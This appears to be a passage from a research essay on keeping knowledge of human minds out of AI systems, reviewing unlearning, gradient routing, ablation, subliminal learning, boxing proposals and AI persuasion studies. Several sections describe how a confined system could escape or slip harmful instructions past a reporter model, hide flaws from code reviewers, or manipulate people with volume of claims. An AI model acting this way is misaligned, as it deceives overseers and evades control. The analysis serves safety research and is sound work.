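Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method that later researchers often use for comparison. They wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and they measured it with four-option questions written by experts. Their method developed into representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It works on a model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, and its loss has two parts:

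*L* = E‖*h*(*f*) − *c* *u*‖² + *α* E‖*h*(*r*) − *h*₀(*r*)‖²

Here *f* is a passage from the forget domain and *r* is one from the retain domain. The activity at one chosen layer is *h* in the model being changed and *h*₀ in the original, and E is the average over passages. *u* is a random direction of length 1, and *c* sets how far to push the activity along it. The first term is small when every forget passage produces the same meaningless activity. The second is small when retain passages produce the same activity as in the original model, and *α* sets the weight of the second term.

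Suppose the activity is only two numbers, and a passage from the forget domain originally produces (3, 4). If *u* is (0.8, 0.6) and *c* is 20, the target is (16, 12), and the first term starts at 13² + 8² = 233. Training lowers this term by moving the activity towards the target, which carries no information that the later layers can use. The target is four times as long as the original activity. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that unlearning works best when the target is longer than the original activity, and proposes setting the target's length in proportion to the original's.

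The random direction described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) was a later simplification. An early version of the method compared the model's activity on prompts such as "You are a novice at penetration testing" and "You are an expert at penetration testing", then pushed the activity in the novice's direction.

With this early version, Li and colleagues reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, about the level of guessing. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model kept most of its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, so the method also removed harmless knowledge closely related to the target.

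Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity did only slightly better than guessing, and an automated search for jailbreaks failed on the two questions they tried. They took this as a sign that the method had done more than hide the information.

### What relearning tests found

Results were less encouraging when models were trained further after unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which relearning recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites another that found unlearning about as easy to undo as ordinary refusal training. Both methods mainly obscured knowledge that the model still had.

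According to the survey, a second weakness is that unlearning can turn words from the forget domain into triggers that make a model's answers worse, even when the question is harmless. This would matter a great deal for knowledge of people, because a model that had unlearned knowledge of human minds might do badly whenever an engineer began a sentence with "I think" or "we want".

These methods may leave knowledge behind only because they are crude. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the best possible case. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an oracle model on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

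When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the oracle in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The removed subject was therefore easy to recover even when a model's behaviour matched the oracle's almost perfectly.

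Unlearning may also change the wrong weights. Checking this requires knowing which weights hold the knowledge, so Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, put knowledge into known weights themselves. They taught existing models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three current unlearning methods to half the groups and examined which weights had changed.

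The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of the unlearning than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. A method that changed weights indiscriminately would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three ordinary methods scored 0.515, although it was very good at stopping the model from giving the addresses. A simple method that was given the location of the right weights scored 0.915, and its model leaked the fewest addresses after further training. But for phone and driving licence numbers, one of the ordinary methods resisted relearning equally well, so a method can sometimes do this without being precise.

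Boglioni and colleagues warn that ordinary models may not store knowledge so locally. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more reason for optimism, reporting that some capabilities depend on particular attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words, and that switching these heads off damages those capabilities. But the experiments were meant to locate capabilities by damaging them, which is easier than removing them reliably.

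### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

The third model in the Korean experiment suggests a way round the problem. In distillation, a new "student" model learns to match the probabilities that an existing "teacher" model assigns to possible next tokens. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models. If the teacher has undergone unlearning, the student learns from its altered behaviour without inheriting the teacher's weights, where the old knowledge remains.

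Lee and colleagues found that students trained this way resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and sometimes almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. How well a student resisted depended on its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher got 62% of addition and subtraction problems right, but also 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems it was meant to forget. Another teacher, trained to spread its probability evenly over possible answers in the forget domain, scored 80% and 1.3%, and its student was harder to retrain.

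Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They damaged it by shrinking every weight and adding noise:

new weight = (1 − *α*) × old weight + *α* × *β* × noise

If *α* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.1, a weight of 0.8 with a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. A higher *α* destroys more of the old knowledge but lengthens the repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as hard to retrain as one that had learned from perfectly filtered data. Producing this model took 60–80% of the computing power of full retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

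The method worked less well on Google's Gemma 2, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. It made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's general knowledge score fell by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the weaker result on the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

Needing so few labels would help greatly with a subject as widespread as human minds. But the student is trained to copy the teacher on ordinary text, which is full of people. If the teacher still predicts that David will look for his wine in the garage, the student will learn to predict it too. The developer would first need a teacher that could no longer make such predictions in novels, emails or bug reports but was still good at everything else, and no one appears to have produced one.

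### Giving a subject its own weights

Developers can also choose during training where the model will store knowledge of a subject. Each step of ordinary training uses a gradient to determine how to change each weight to reduce the loss. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to block some of these changes depending on the text, so that passages from the forget domain change only a chosen part of the model. The developer later deletes that part.

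Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version, selective gradient masking. They reserve a few components in every layer for the forget domain and treat text in three ways, depending on its label:

| Label | Weights the model uses to predict the text | Weights the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | All | Reserved weights only |
| Retain domain | All but the reserved weights | All but the reserved weights |
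| None | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model can work without them because it was trained to do so on the text labelled as part of the retain domain.

Routing's main advantage over filtering is that it better handles text the labels miss. With filtering, the model learns from a missed passage as it would from any other. With routing, the reserved weights soon become good at predicting the forget domain, so a missed passage tends to change them more than the rest of the model. Deleting those weights then removes much of what the model learned from the passage.

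Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish. They trained a 64-million-parameter model and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one test they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. By that measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model, compared with 100% for a filter that missed the same amount. Leakage stayed at 2% or less even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, although the largest was tiny by current standards.

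If no Spanish text slips through, filtering works at least as well and costs less, but real labels are rarely that good. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues used to filter dangerous biology had 44% precision at 98% recall, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

They therefore also tried a more realistic task, removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one label, so articles on other subjects could still contain some biology. They compared routing with two filters, a weak one that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. For each result, they estimated how much less computing power an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well.

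For biology, the reduction was 99% with routing and 95% and 96% with the filters, corresponding to compute slowdowns of about 100×, 20× and 25×. For the three neighbouring subjects, the reduction was 38% with routing, 67% with the strict filter and 7% with the weak one. Routing therefore removed more biology than the strict filter while preserving more of the related knowledge. Routing also caused a reduction of about 5% in general knowledge, while the filtered models improved because more of their training covered it.

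The routed model was also hard to retrain. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, the same as the strictly filtered model and about seven times as many as a model treated with RMU. Some of the knowledge came back quickly at first, so the deletion may have been partly superficial. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, a user could supply the missing information in a prompt.

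*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports similar results for a related method in an 800-million-parameter model. The researchers isolated knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The method removed this knowledge about as well as filtering did when the labels were complete, and removed far more than filtering when they were partial.

With routing, a developer can also get two models from one training run by keeping a copy from before the deletion. In the Wikipedia experiment, the usual settings made this copy poor at biology too. Looser settings made it much better at biology, and deleting the reserved weights still removed most of that knowledge. A laboratory could give the full version to a few staff who design drug trials and use the reduced one for chemistry.

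### Routing knowledge about people

Shilov and colleagues came closest to studying knowledge of human society in a second Wikipedia experiment, which used articles on the military and warfare as the forget domain. Routing again offered a better trade-off than either filter. These articles cover institutions and some of the reasons people fight, but they are still a bounded subject that can be labeled in an encyclopedia.

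In the invented example of a trillion tokens, a filter with 95% recall missed 20 billion tokens about people. If leakage were between 0.5% and 2%, as in the Spanish experiment, routing would reduce the effect of the missed text to that of 100 million to 400 million tokens. The lower figure is small enough that people could have chosen that much text by hand.

There are good reasons to expect this method to work less well for knowledge of people than for Spanish. The reserved weights can easily specialise in Spanish because Spanish and English use mostly different words, but a story that depends on a false belief uses the same words as one that doesn't. Text about people might also be 40% of the data instead of 4%, so the reserved part would have to be far larger than in these experiments, where it included one attention head in 32. If Sahin and colleagues' results hold more widely, the model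 could also learn to track false beliefs from code, outside the reserved weights.

### Switching off theory of mind

Researchers have also tried to disable theory of mind in trained models through ablation. This means switching off part of a model, usually by setting it to zero, to find out what that part contributes. If a small set of components handled only reasoning about minds, a developer might be able to remove that ability without labelling any training data.

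Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for such a set among the individual weights of 15 models, most with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each weight, they estimated how much a small change would increase the model's error on false-belief stories. They selected the most sensitive weights, a few in every 100,000, and excluded any that were also important for ordinary text. They then replaced each selected weight with the average of the other weights in the same part of the model.

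In the 14 models that use a common method of encoding word positions, the average score on theory-of-mind questions fell by about 12 percentage points. The smallest effect was close to zero, and the largest was in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose score fell from 66.9% to 43.4%. Changing the same number of weights at random had almost no effect. Perplexity on ordinary text usually rose only a little, though in that Qwen model it rose from 6.85 to 8.12.

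These figures probably overstate the typical effect. Wu and colleagues tried about 25 settings for each model and reported the one that did the most damage, without margins of error. The scores also include control stories in which nobody is mistaken. The Qwen model got worse at all of these, including one in which nobody moves the object and the character only has to look where he left it. An instruction-tuned version of the same model improved from 18.5% to 54.5% on one kind of false-belief question but got much worse at some of the controls.

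The weights seem to support more than theory of mind. After the change, the models were worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and at most subjects in a broad knowledge test. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to how these models track the position of each word. A model that loses track of positions will struggle to follow a repair manual as well as a story about who saw what. The fifteenth model, Jamba, encodes positions differently. None of the settings made its theory of mind worse, and its average score rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.4%.

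### Does pragmatic language suffer too?

*On Emergent Social World Models* presents evidence that theory of mind shares mechanisms with pragmatic language, the use of context to work out what a speaker means. Part of the evidence is a correlation of 0.68 between scores on tests of the two abilities, across 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. This could simply mean that more capable models are better at both, so the researchers also ran ablations on 20 of the models.

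The researchers gave each model stories that required reasoning about minds, along with similar stories that did not. For example, one story was about a man whose keys someone had moved, and its counterpart was about a printed bus schedule that was now out of date. They identified the units (single numbers in a layer's output) whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, and set those units to zero, up to 1% of all units. As a control, they set to zero an equal number of units whose activity differed least.

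The ablation lowered performance on theory of mind by 0.25 (95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, 0.14 to 0.35) and on pragmatic language by 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39). If these effects are in log-odds, as is normal in such analyses, they would reduce a score of 60% to about 54% and 53% respectively. Damaging the components that a model uses for theory of mind therefore tends to damage its pragmatic language too.

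However, switching off the control units also hurt performance, so most of this damage was not specific to those components. Switching off the theory-of-mind units instead had an additional effect of only 0.06 on theory of mind (0.02 to 0.11) and 0.07 on pragmatic language (0.02 to 0.12), or one or two percentage points in the same example. The additional effect on basic tests of grammar and inference was 0.13, but the interval ran from −0.10 to 0.35. The results do not clearly show that pragmatic language suffered more than these basic skills.

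The researchers selected units in eight ways, and the additional damage was clear mainly when they used stories about mistaken beliefs or economic games. Ablating units selected with stories about irony and deceit, which are closest to pragmatic language, did not have the expected effect, and the researchers cannot explain why. Ablation also did about as much harm to entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to the objects in a text. That fits Wu and colleagues' results and suggests that the two abilities may overlap partly because both depend on keeping track of a situation.

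### What ablation can't settle

An ablation shows only what a finished model relies on, so it can't establish that a system trained without theory of mind would be bad at understanding its users. The finished model has had no chance to adjust to the loss, whereas a model trained without the ability might find another way to understand an indirect request. Shilov and colleagues' routed models lost little general knowledge when the reserved weights were removed, because they had learned to work without them. Jamba, too, could answer false-belief questions without the sensitive weights found in the other models.

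A small effect from ablation also does not prove that two abilities are independent, because the model may have spare components that take over when a researcher switches off the main ones. If pragmatic language can develop only after a model has learned something about beliefs, a model trained without that knowledge could do much worse than any of the ablated models.

Routing offers a more direct test. A researcher could label passages that depend on someone's beliefs or intentions, confine what the model learns from them to reserved weights, delete those weights, and then test the model's pragmatic language. For comparison, the researcher could do the same to a second model with an equal amount of unrelated text. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

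The researcher would need to label passages carefully, because those about beliefs also contain much of the irony and indirect speech from which a model learns pragmatic language. They could keep simple requests in the retain domain and test whether the model still learned them. If the model treated "can you pass the salt?" as a request but could not predict where David would look for his wine, this would show that a developer could remove at least some theory of mind without losing basic pragmatic language.

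## How knowledge of humans comes back

A developer who had kept knowledge of people out of a model, or deleted the weights that held it, would still have to stop that knowledge from coming back. A model can learn it from stray fragments of text, another model's output, or its own users, or infer it from indirect evidence.

### Stray fragments

GPT-2 learned its basic French from fragments. In one that Rathi and Radford quote, an English speaker admits he isn't especially clever, then adds what he calls a French saying, "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" (I am not a fool). The surrounding English identifies the phrase as French and gives a clue to its meaning.

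A document filter would have to discard a whole page of English to remove those six French words, which is one reason Rathi and Radford filter single tokens. They also cite research showing that tokens in the same document can differ greatly in how much they influence what a model writes. A short aside may therefore affect the model more than its length suggests.

Passing remarks about people are harder to find in training data than French text is. A chemistry paper might mention that its authors repeated a measurement because a reviewer doubted the first result. The remark contains no unusual words that identify it as information about minds, but it shows that scientists distrust one another's results and are reassured by repetition.

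How much a model learns from such remarks probably depends on its size. GPT-2's French was only basic, and the Pythia models failed false-belief tests after training on hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text. Scattered remarks are therefore unlikely to teach a small model much about minds, though a larger model may learn more from each one.

### Inference from traces

Data can also reveal facts about people without stating them. Kumar and Garrabrant return to their transport example in *Thoughts on Human Models* to make this point. A transport system serves people, so it is hard even to specify the problem without describing them. If the expected journeys peak at eight in the morning and six in the evening, five days out of seven, the passengers probably have a working week. A limit on the slope of a ramp gives information about their bodies. A puzzle usually reveals less, but more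 if its designer based it on a human problem.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues had already treated these traces as an opportunity in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). People have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot could learn some of what they want just by looking. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

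Their algorithm considers every history *τ* that could have led to the room's present state *s*₀, and looks for the preferences *θ* that make this state most probable:

*p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *θ*), summed over all histories *τ* that end in *s*₀

Suppose a careless person breaks any given vase half the time and a careful person never does. If the robot starts out thinking that Alice is equally likely to be either, one intact vase raises the probability that she is careful to two thirds. Ten intact vases raise it to 99.9%.

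In small simulated worlds, a robot avoided a vase, and it picked apples after seeing that Alice had already put two in a basket. When it saw that a battery was missing and a toy train was running, it inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and later gave the train the other battery. But it broke a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because that vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it.

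The researchers had told the robot how its world worked and which features to consider, including the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the method to more complicated simulated robots by training a network to work backwards from what the robot sees. The extended method did fairly well with only a few observations, though according to the paper, such information can't fully replace other ways of specifying a task. Both algorithms also search for human preferences because their designers built them to. A science system would have a reason to infer preferences only if doing so improved its score.

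Language models can make such inferences without being told to. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could work out a fact that a developer had censored from its training data. They further trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and other places, such as Sydney. No single statement identified the city, and the researchers left out all places within 2,000 kilometres of it, but distances to three known places are usually enough to fix a point on the globe.

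The city was Paris, one of five the researchers used, with about 5,000 statements for each. On average, the trained models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also answer questions about the local food, all without writing out any reasoning. In another experiment, the models were trained on the results of single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' answers were not very accurate, but they differed enough for the researchers to tell which coin 22 of the 24 models had trained on.

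Treutlein and colleagues found this ability unreliable and thought it unlikely to matter for safety in the models of the time. They also built special datasets to study it, whereas ordinary training data contains much irrelevant material. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and today's leading models are far more capable than either.

The models' earlier training had covered where Paris is and what people eat there, so they only had to connect a new label to that knowledge. This makes narrow filters, such as the one Skladany's ban would require, more vulnerable than broad ones. A system trained on Go and formal proofs would have far less knowledge to connect a stray clue to.

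Programmers have lasting habits in how they name variables, divide up a task and handle errors. A model trained on many people's programs can learn to recognise them by these habits, much as chess models recognise players by their moves. A developer can rename the variables and delete the comments in the training data, but the structure of each program remains. Recognising an author does little to help a system deceive him, but knowing which mistakes he tends to make could help it hide a flaw in code that he reviews.

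### Data from other models

A developer short of suitable training data might ask a general model to write proofs, programs or exercises, and then remove anything that mentions people. The remaining risk is subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait of another from data that seems unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else, train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and ask the student its favourite animal. In one of the paper's experiments, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

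The numbers can carry a preference because a model uses the same weights to produce numbers and words. A change that makes "wolf" more likely also slightly changes which numbers the model picks, and a student that learns to pick the same numbers may change in a similar way. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier research traced most of the effect to the few positions where teachers with different traits would pick different tokens.

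Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that a model's connection between wolves and certain numbers is largely an accident of its starting weights, so a student with different starting weights would not make the same connection. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between two unrelated families of models, OLMo and Qwen. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, a Qwen student favoured cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before.

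Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a developer can reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by generating data with an unrelated model. They ran thousands of experiments with small base models, comparing each student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference to control students trained on numbers from a teacher without it.

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
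|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

More students exceeded every control than chance would produce, so the effect doesn't require a shared origin, though a shared origin makes it much stronger. The largest effects between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to make the students worse at ordinary text.

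Transfer was easier when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as in distillation. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is partly because the teacher gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability even when a text never mentions bears, and the student copies that. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the calculation, the effect became much smaller, though some of it remained when both models had the same origin.

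Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and usually weakened or vanished when they tested the student with a different system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). But Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation.

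A fondness for wolves is much simpler than a theory of mind. *Beyond Owls* (2026) is more relevant because it reports the transfer of skills. A student trained on unrelated data from a teacher that was good at counting letters improved its accuracy at the task from 27.3% to 59.8%. Students also learned to predict the output of a small, randomly generated network, which they could not have known about beforehand. But this required the teacher's full probabilities, and the students never became as good as their teachers.

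These student models had already learned from human text, so they had concepts of animals, letters and people that a hidden signal could strengthen. A science system without such concepts would have much less to strengthen, and it would probably learn more about humans from the visible content of the generated data, such as a programming exercise about late rent payments. Copying a teacher model that has been through unlearning carries more risk, because the student is trained on all of the teacher's probabilities. Even so, the students in Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments were much harder to retrain than their teachers.

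### Knowledge gained in use

Even a system that avoided all these leaks would meet people once it was in use. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use withheld information when it appeared in the prompt, and a search tool lets a system fetch such information itself. For example, if a hospital rejects the system's design for a new ward, the system can look up why nurses dislike long corridors.

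Knowledge from a prompt is temporary unless the system keeps a memory or the developer trains it on the conversation. Training may also teach a system more than a prompt can. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the distance statements in a prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the city. They didn't let it reason in writing, so a current model might do much better. Still, a developer who trains a system on thousands of user conversations could give it knowledge of people that no single conversation would have given it.

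Ratings are another source of knowledge about humans. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit of information, but a million of them could carry a great deal. A system that learns from ratings could learn to exploit raters as well as to help them.

Replacing the raters with an AI judge would not fully solve this, because the judge has its own model of what people like. The judge may also pass on other traits, whereas a proof assistant has none to pass on. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes student models that acquired a judge's trait from its scores alone. The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, judge, task material and trait, and the trait passed to the student in some but not others. The trait's influence on the scores was one or two orders of magnitude smaller than that of everything else the judge rewarded.

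### Inputs from another universe

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, proposed an unusually strict way to block these routes in a 2022 post, *Side-channels: input versus output*. Developers would give a system only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds had built AI and atoms behaved differently. They would also run it in a sandbox without a clock, a network connection or a source of randomness. He argues that a system built for one task could not then learn particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry.

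Bayes' theorem explains why the rule would work. A system that wonders which universe it is in can update its opinion like this:

new odds = old odds × *p*(data | our universe) / *p*(data | other universe)

If the data are equally likely in both universes, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however intelligent the system is. But many small lapses can change the odds greatly. If each of 1,000 independent puzzles is only 1% more likely in our universe, together they multiply the odds by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

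The sandbox guards against clues from the computer itself. A deterministic program gives the same output for the same input on any machine that runs it correctly, so its output can't depend on what is happening in the room. Commenters on the post looked for exceptions. One pointed out that rounding errors could reveal how many processor cores had shared a sum, and another said that a program might use memory faults as a crude clock.

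Davidad replied that memory in large computing clusters has between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours, while training GPT-3 took one to three million device-hours. At those rates, the whole run would be expected to have at most about 0.06 faults. Either way, rounding errors reveal facts about computer chips, which are only distantly related to human weaknesses, and the choice of inputs matters much more.

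Self-play in Go is davidad's best example of a suitable input. He also suggests a physics simulator full of randomly shaped objects, which would be riskier but more useful for engineering. The random programs in Cowsik and colleagues' experiment come close to meeting the rule. Protein structures and hurricane records break it because they depend on the laws of our universe. The rule doesn't prevent a system from reasoning about agents in general, as Leela does when it predicts its opponents' mistakes.

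Another post, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, adopted davidad's argument and added that such precautions need not reduce performance at all. It expressed hope that a system could still work on technology, and perhaps even learn about the human economy. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that these hopes contradict the rule, because an economy depends on the species that runs it. An octopus economy, for example, would have a different chemical industry and, being underwater, a different clothing industry.

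Byrnes's main example is designing a faster computer chip. An AI would need to know in detail how present factories work, which tools are available and how compilers behave. It would also need a description in English of what counts as a working chip, and preferably a conversation about the compromises. A more capable system could also buy land for a factory, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. He thought that at best a few very narrow parts of this work would be the same in another universe. The post's author conceded that this might be a big problem, but still wanted to test how much a confined system could do.

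Byrnes is right about the rule as davidad states it. The sandbox may be little burden, but the restriction on inputs rules out nearly all applied science. A developer worried mainly about manipulation could use a weaker rule that keeps our physics and changes only the minds that built the AI. This rule would allow most weather measurements, data on many chemical reactions, and the genomes of wild bacteria. It would still exclude code, published papers and any request from a user, so people would have to translate every practical problem into a form with no trace of people in it.

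### A scientist that reads only Sumerian

*The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, a January 2024 post by Alexandre Variengien and his co-authors, suggests a way to keep the useful data. Developers would translate a large body of scientific writing into Sumerian, a language that died out thousands of years ago, and train a "scientist" AI only on the translations. A second, less capable AI, the "reporter", would translate the scientist's output into English only if it concerned medical research. Human operators would communicate with the scientist only through the reporter.

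A scientist AI that wanted to manipulate its operators would first have to get past the reporter. If it escaped, it would struggle to persuade anyone online in Sumerian, and using the language outside the study of ancient texts would look suspicious. The authors chose Sumerian because probably fewer than 1,000 people understand it well and it is unrelated to any living language, yet enough of it survives that a translation model might learn it. They say Latin or an invented language might also work, and they don't vouch for this exact plan.

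The plan restricts what the system can say to people but does little to restrict what it knows about them. Translated into Sumerian, the story of David and his wine would still involve the same false belief, and the scientific papers would still contain the same information about reviewers, patients and regulators. The scientist's training text would also be another model's output, which makes subliminal learning possible, though the scientist could learn far more from the content of the papers.

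Commenters found several ways around the language barrier. An escaped system could use a translator or break into computers without persuading anyone. A dishonest one could send the reporter instructions for a genuine medical experiment with a harmful side effect that nobody noticed. The reporter would pass them on because they concern medical research.

The scientist could keep far more of its usefulness than a system under davidad's rule, but the translation creates problems of its own. One commenter guessed that the plan might double the cost of training, because a developer would have to pretrain a separate model for it. Sumerian has no word for paracetamol, so experts would have to invent much of the vocabulary of modern medicine. People would also find it harder to follow the scientist's written reasoning. One commenter thought this was reason enough to stay with English if the system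 did most of its thinking in writing. Variengien's side agreed that this was a major drawback and suggested a slightly smarter reporter that could answer questions about the reasoning. But that reporter would need to know more about the people asking.

Both proposals depend on developers keeping the system isolated after building it. *Boxing might work but we won't use it* (2023) gives up on confinement on the grounds that developers won't use it, not on technical grounds. Microsoft had just released a version of Bing that appeared to run GPT-4 with direct internet access, and free software such as LangChain already let anyone connect a language model to the web.

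## How much manipulation risk is removed

To manipulate someone, an AI system needs a way to reach them, a reason to influence them, a way to predict how they will respond, and a way to act on them, such as language. Leaving out knowledge of humans mainly makes prediction harder.

Leaving out knowledge of humans does little to limit a system's access to people, because someone has to read its output for it to be useful. Whether the system has a reason to influence people depends mostly on what training rewards. A system rewarded for work that people approve of has a reason to influence them, while one rewarded only when a proof assistant accepts its work has much less. The system will lack language only if the developer leaves out prose as well, and even then a system that outputs only molecules could mislead a chemist with a molecule that passes a weak test.

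Removing any one requirement completely would prevent manipulation. But prediction is a matter of degree, and repeated attempts can make up for poor prediction. If a blind attempt works one time in a hundred, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A person would notice 300 clumsy lies but might not notice 300 small variations in how a system presents its results.

### What makes current models persuasive

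If models persuade people mainly through psychological insight, removing that insight should make the models much less persuasive. The largest relevant study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

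Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times as much pretraining compute added only about 1.6 points. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that apparently differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change opinion most. This added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for two open Llama models, and made one of them, with 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as an earlier GPT-4o. The predictor is a model of how people respond, so knowledge of humans did help. It helped much less with models that their developers had already refined, where the average gain was 0.6 points.

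Knowledge of the individual made little difference. Giving a model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, or training it on such details, added 0.4 points on average. Established psychological techniques did not do especially well. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their experiences, worked worse than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than that basic instruction.

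Each additional factual claim in a conversation, true or not, was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to focus on information, the later GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling a Llama model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

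Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation by slowing the AI down. Their human competitors included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI beat them by 4.6 points, and still led by 4.1 after the debaters spent eight hours studying its methods. Its lead over these coached debaters disappeared when the researchers matched it to their pace and length, limiting it to replies of about 50 words sent after about a minute and a half.

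The limits cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. They also changed the length and speed of the replies, so the experiment cannot fully isolate the effect of the claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, however, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

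The AI was also better at raising money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity after talking either to an AI or to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had worked for that charity for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7. These effects faded, as did the political ones. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Even a temporary effect could do harm if a developer's reviewers approved a bad design before it faded.

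### Manipulative techniques

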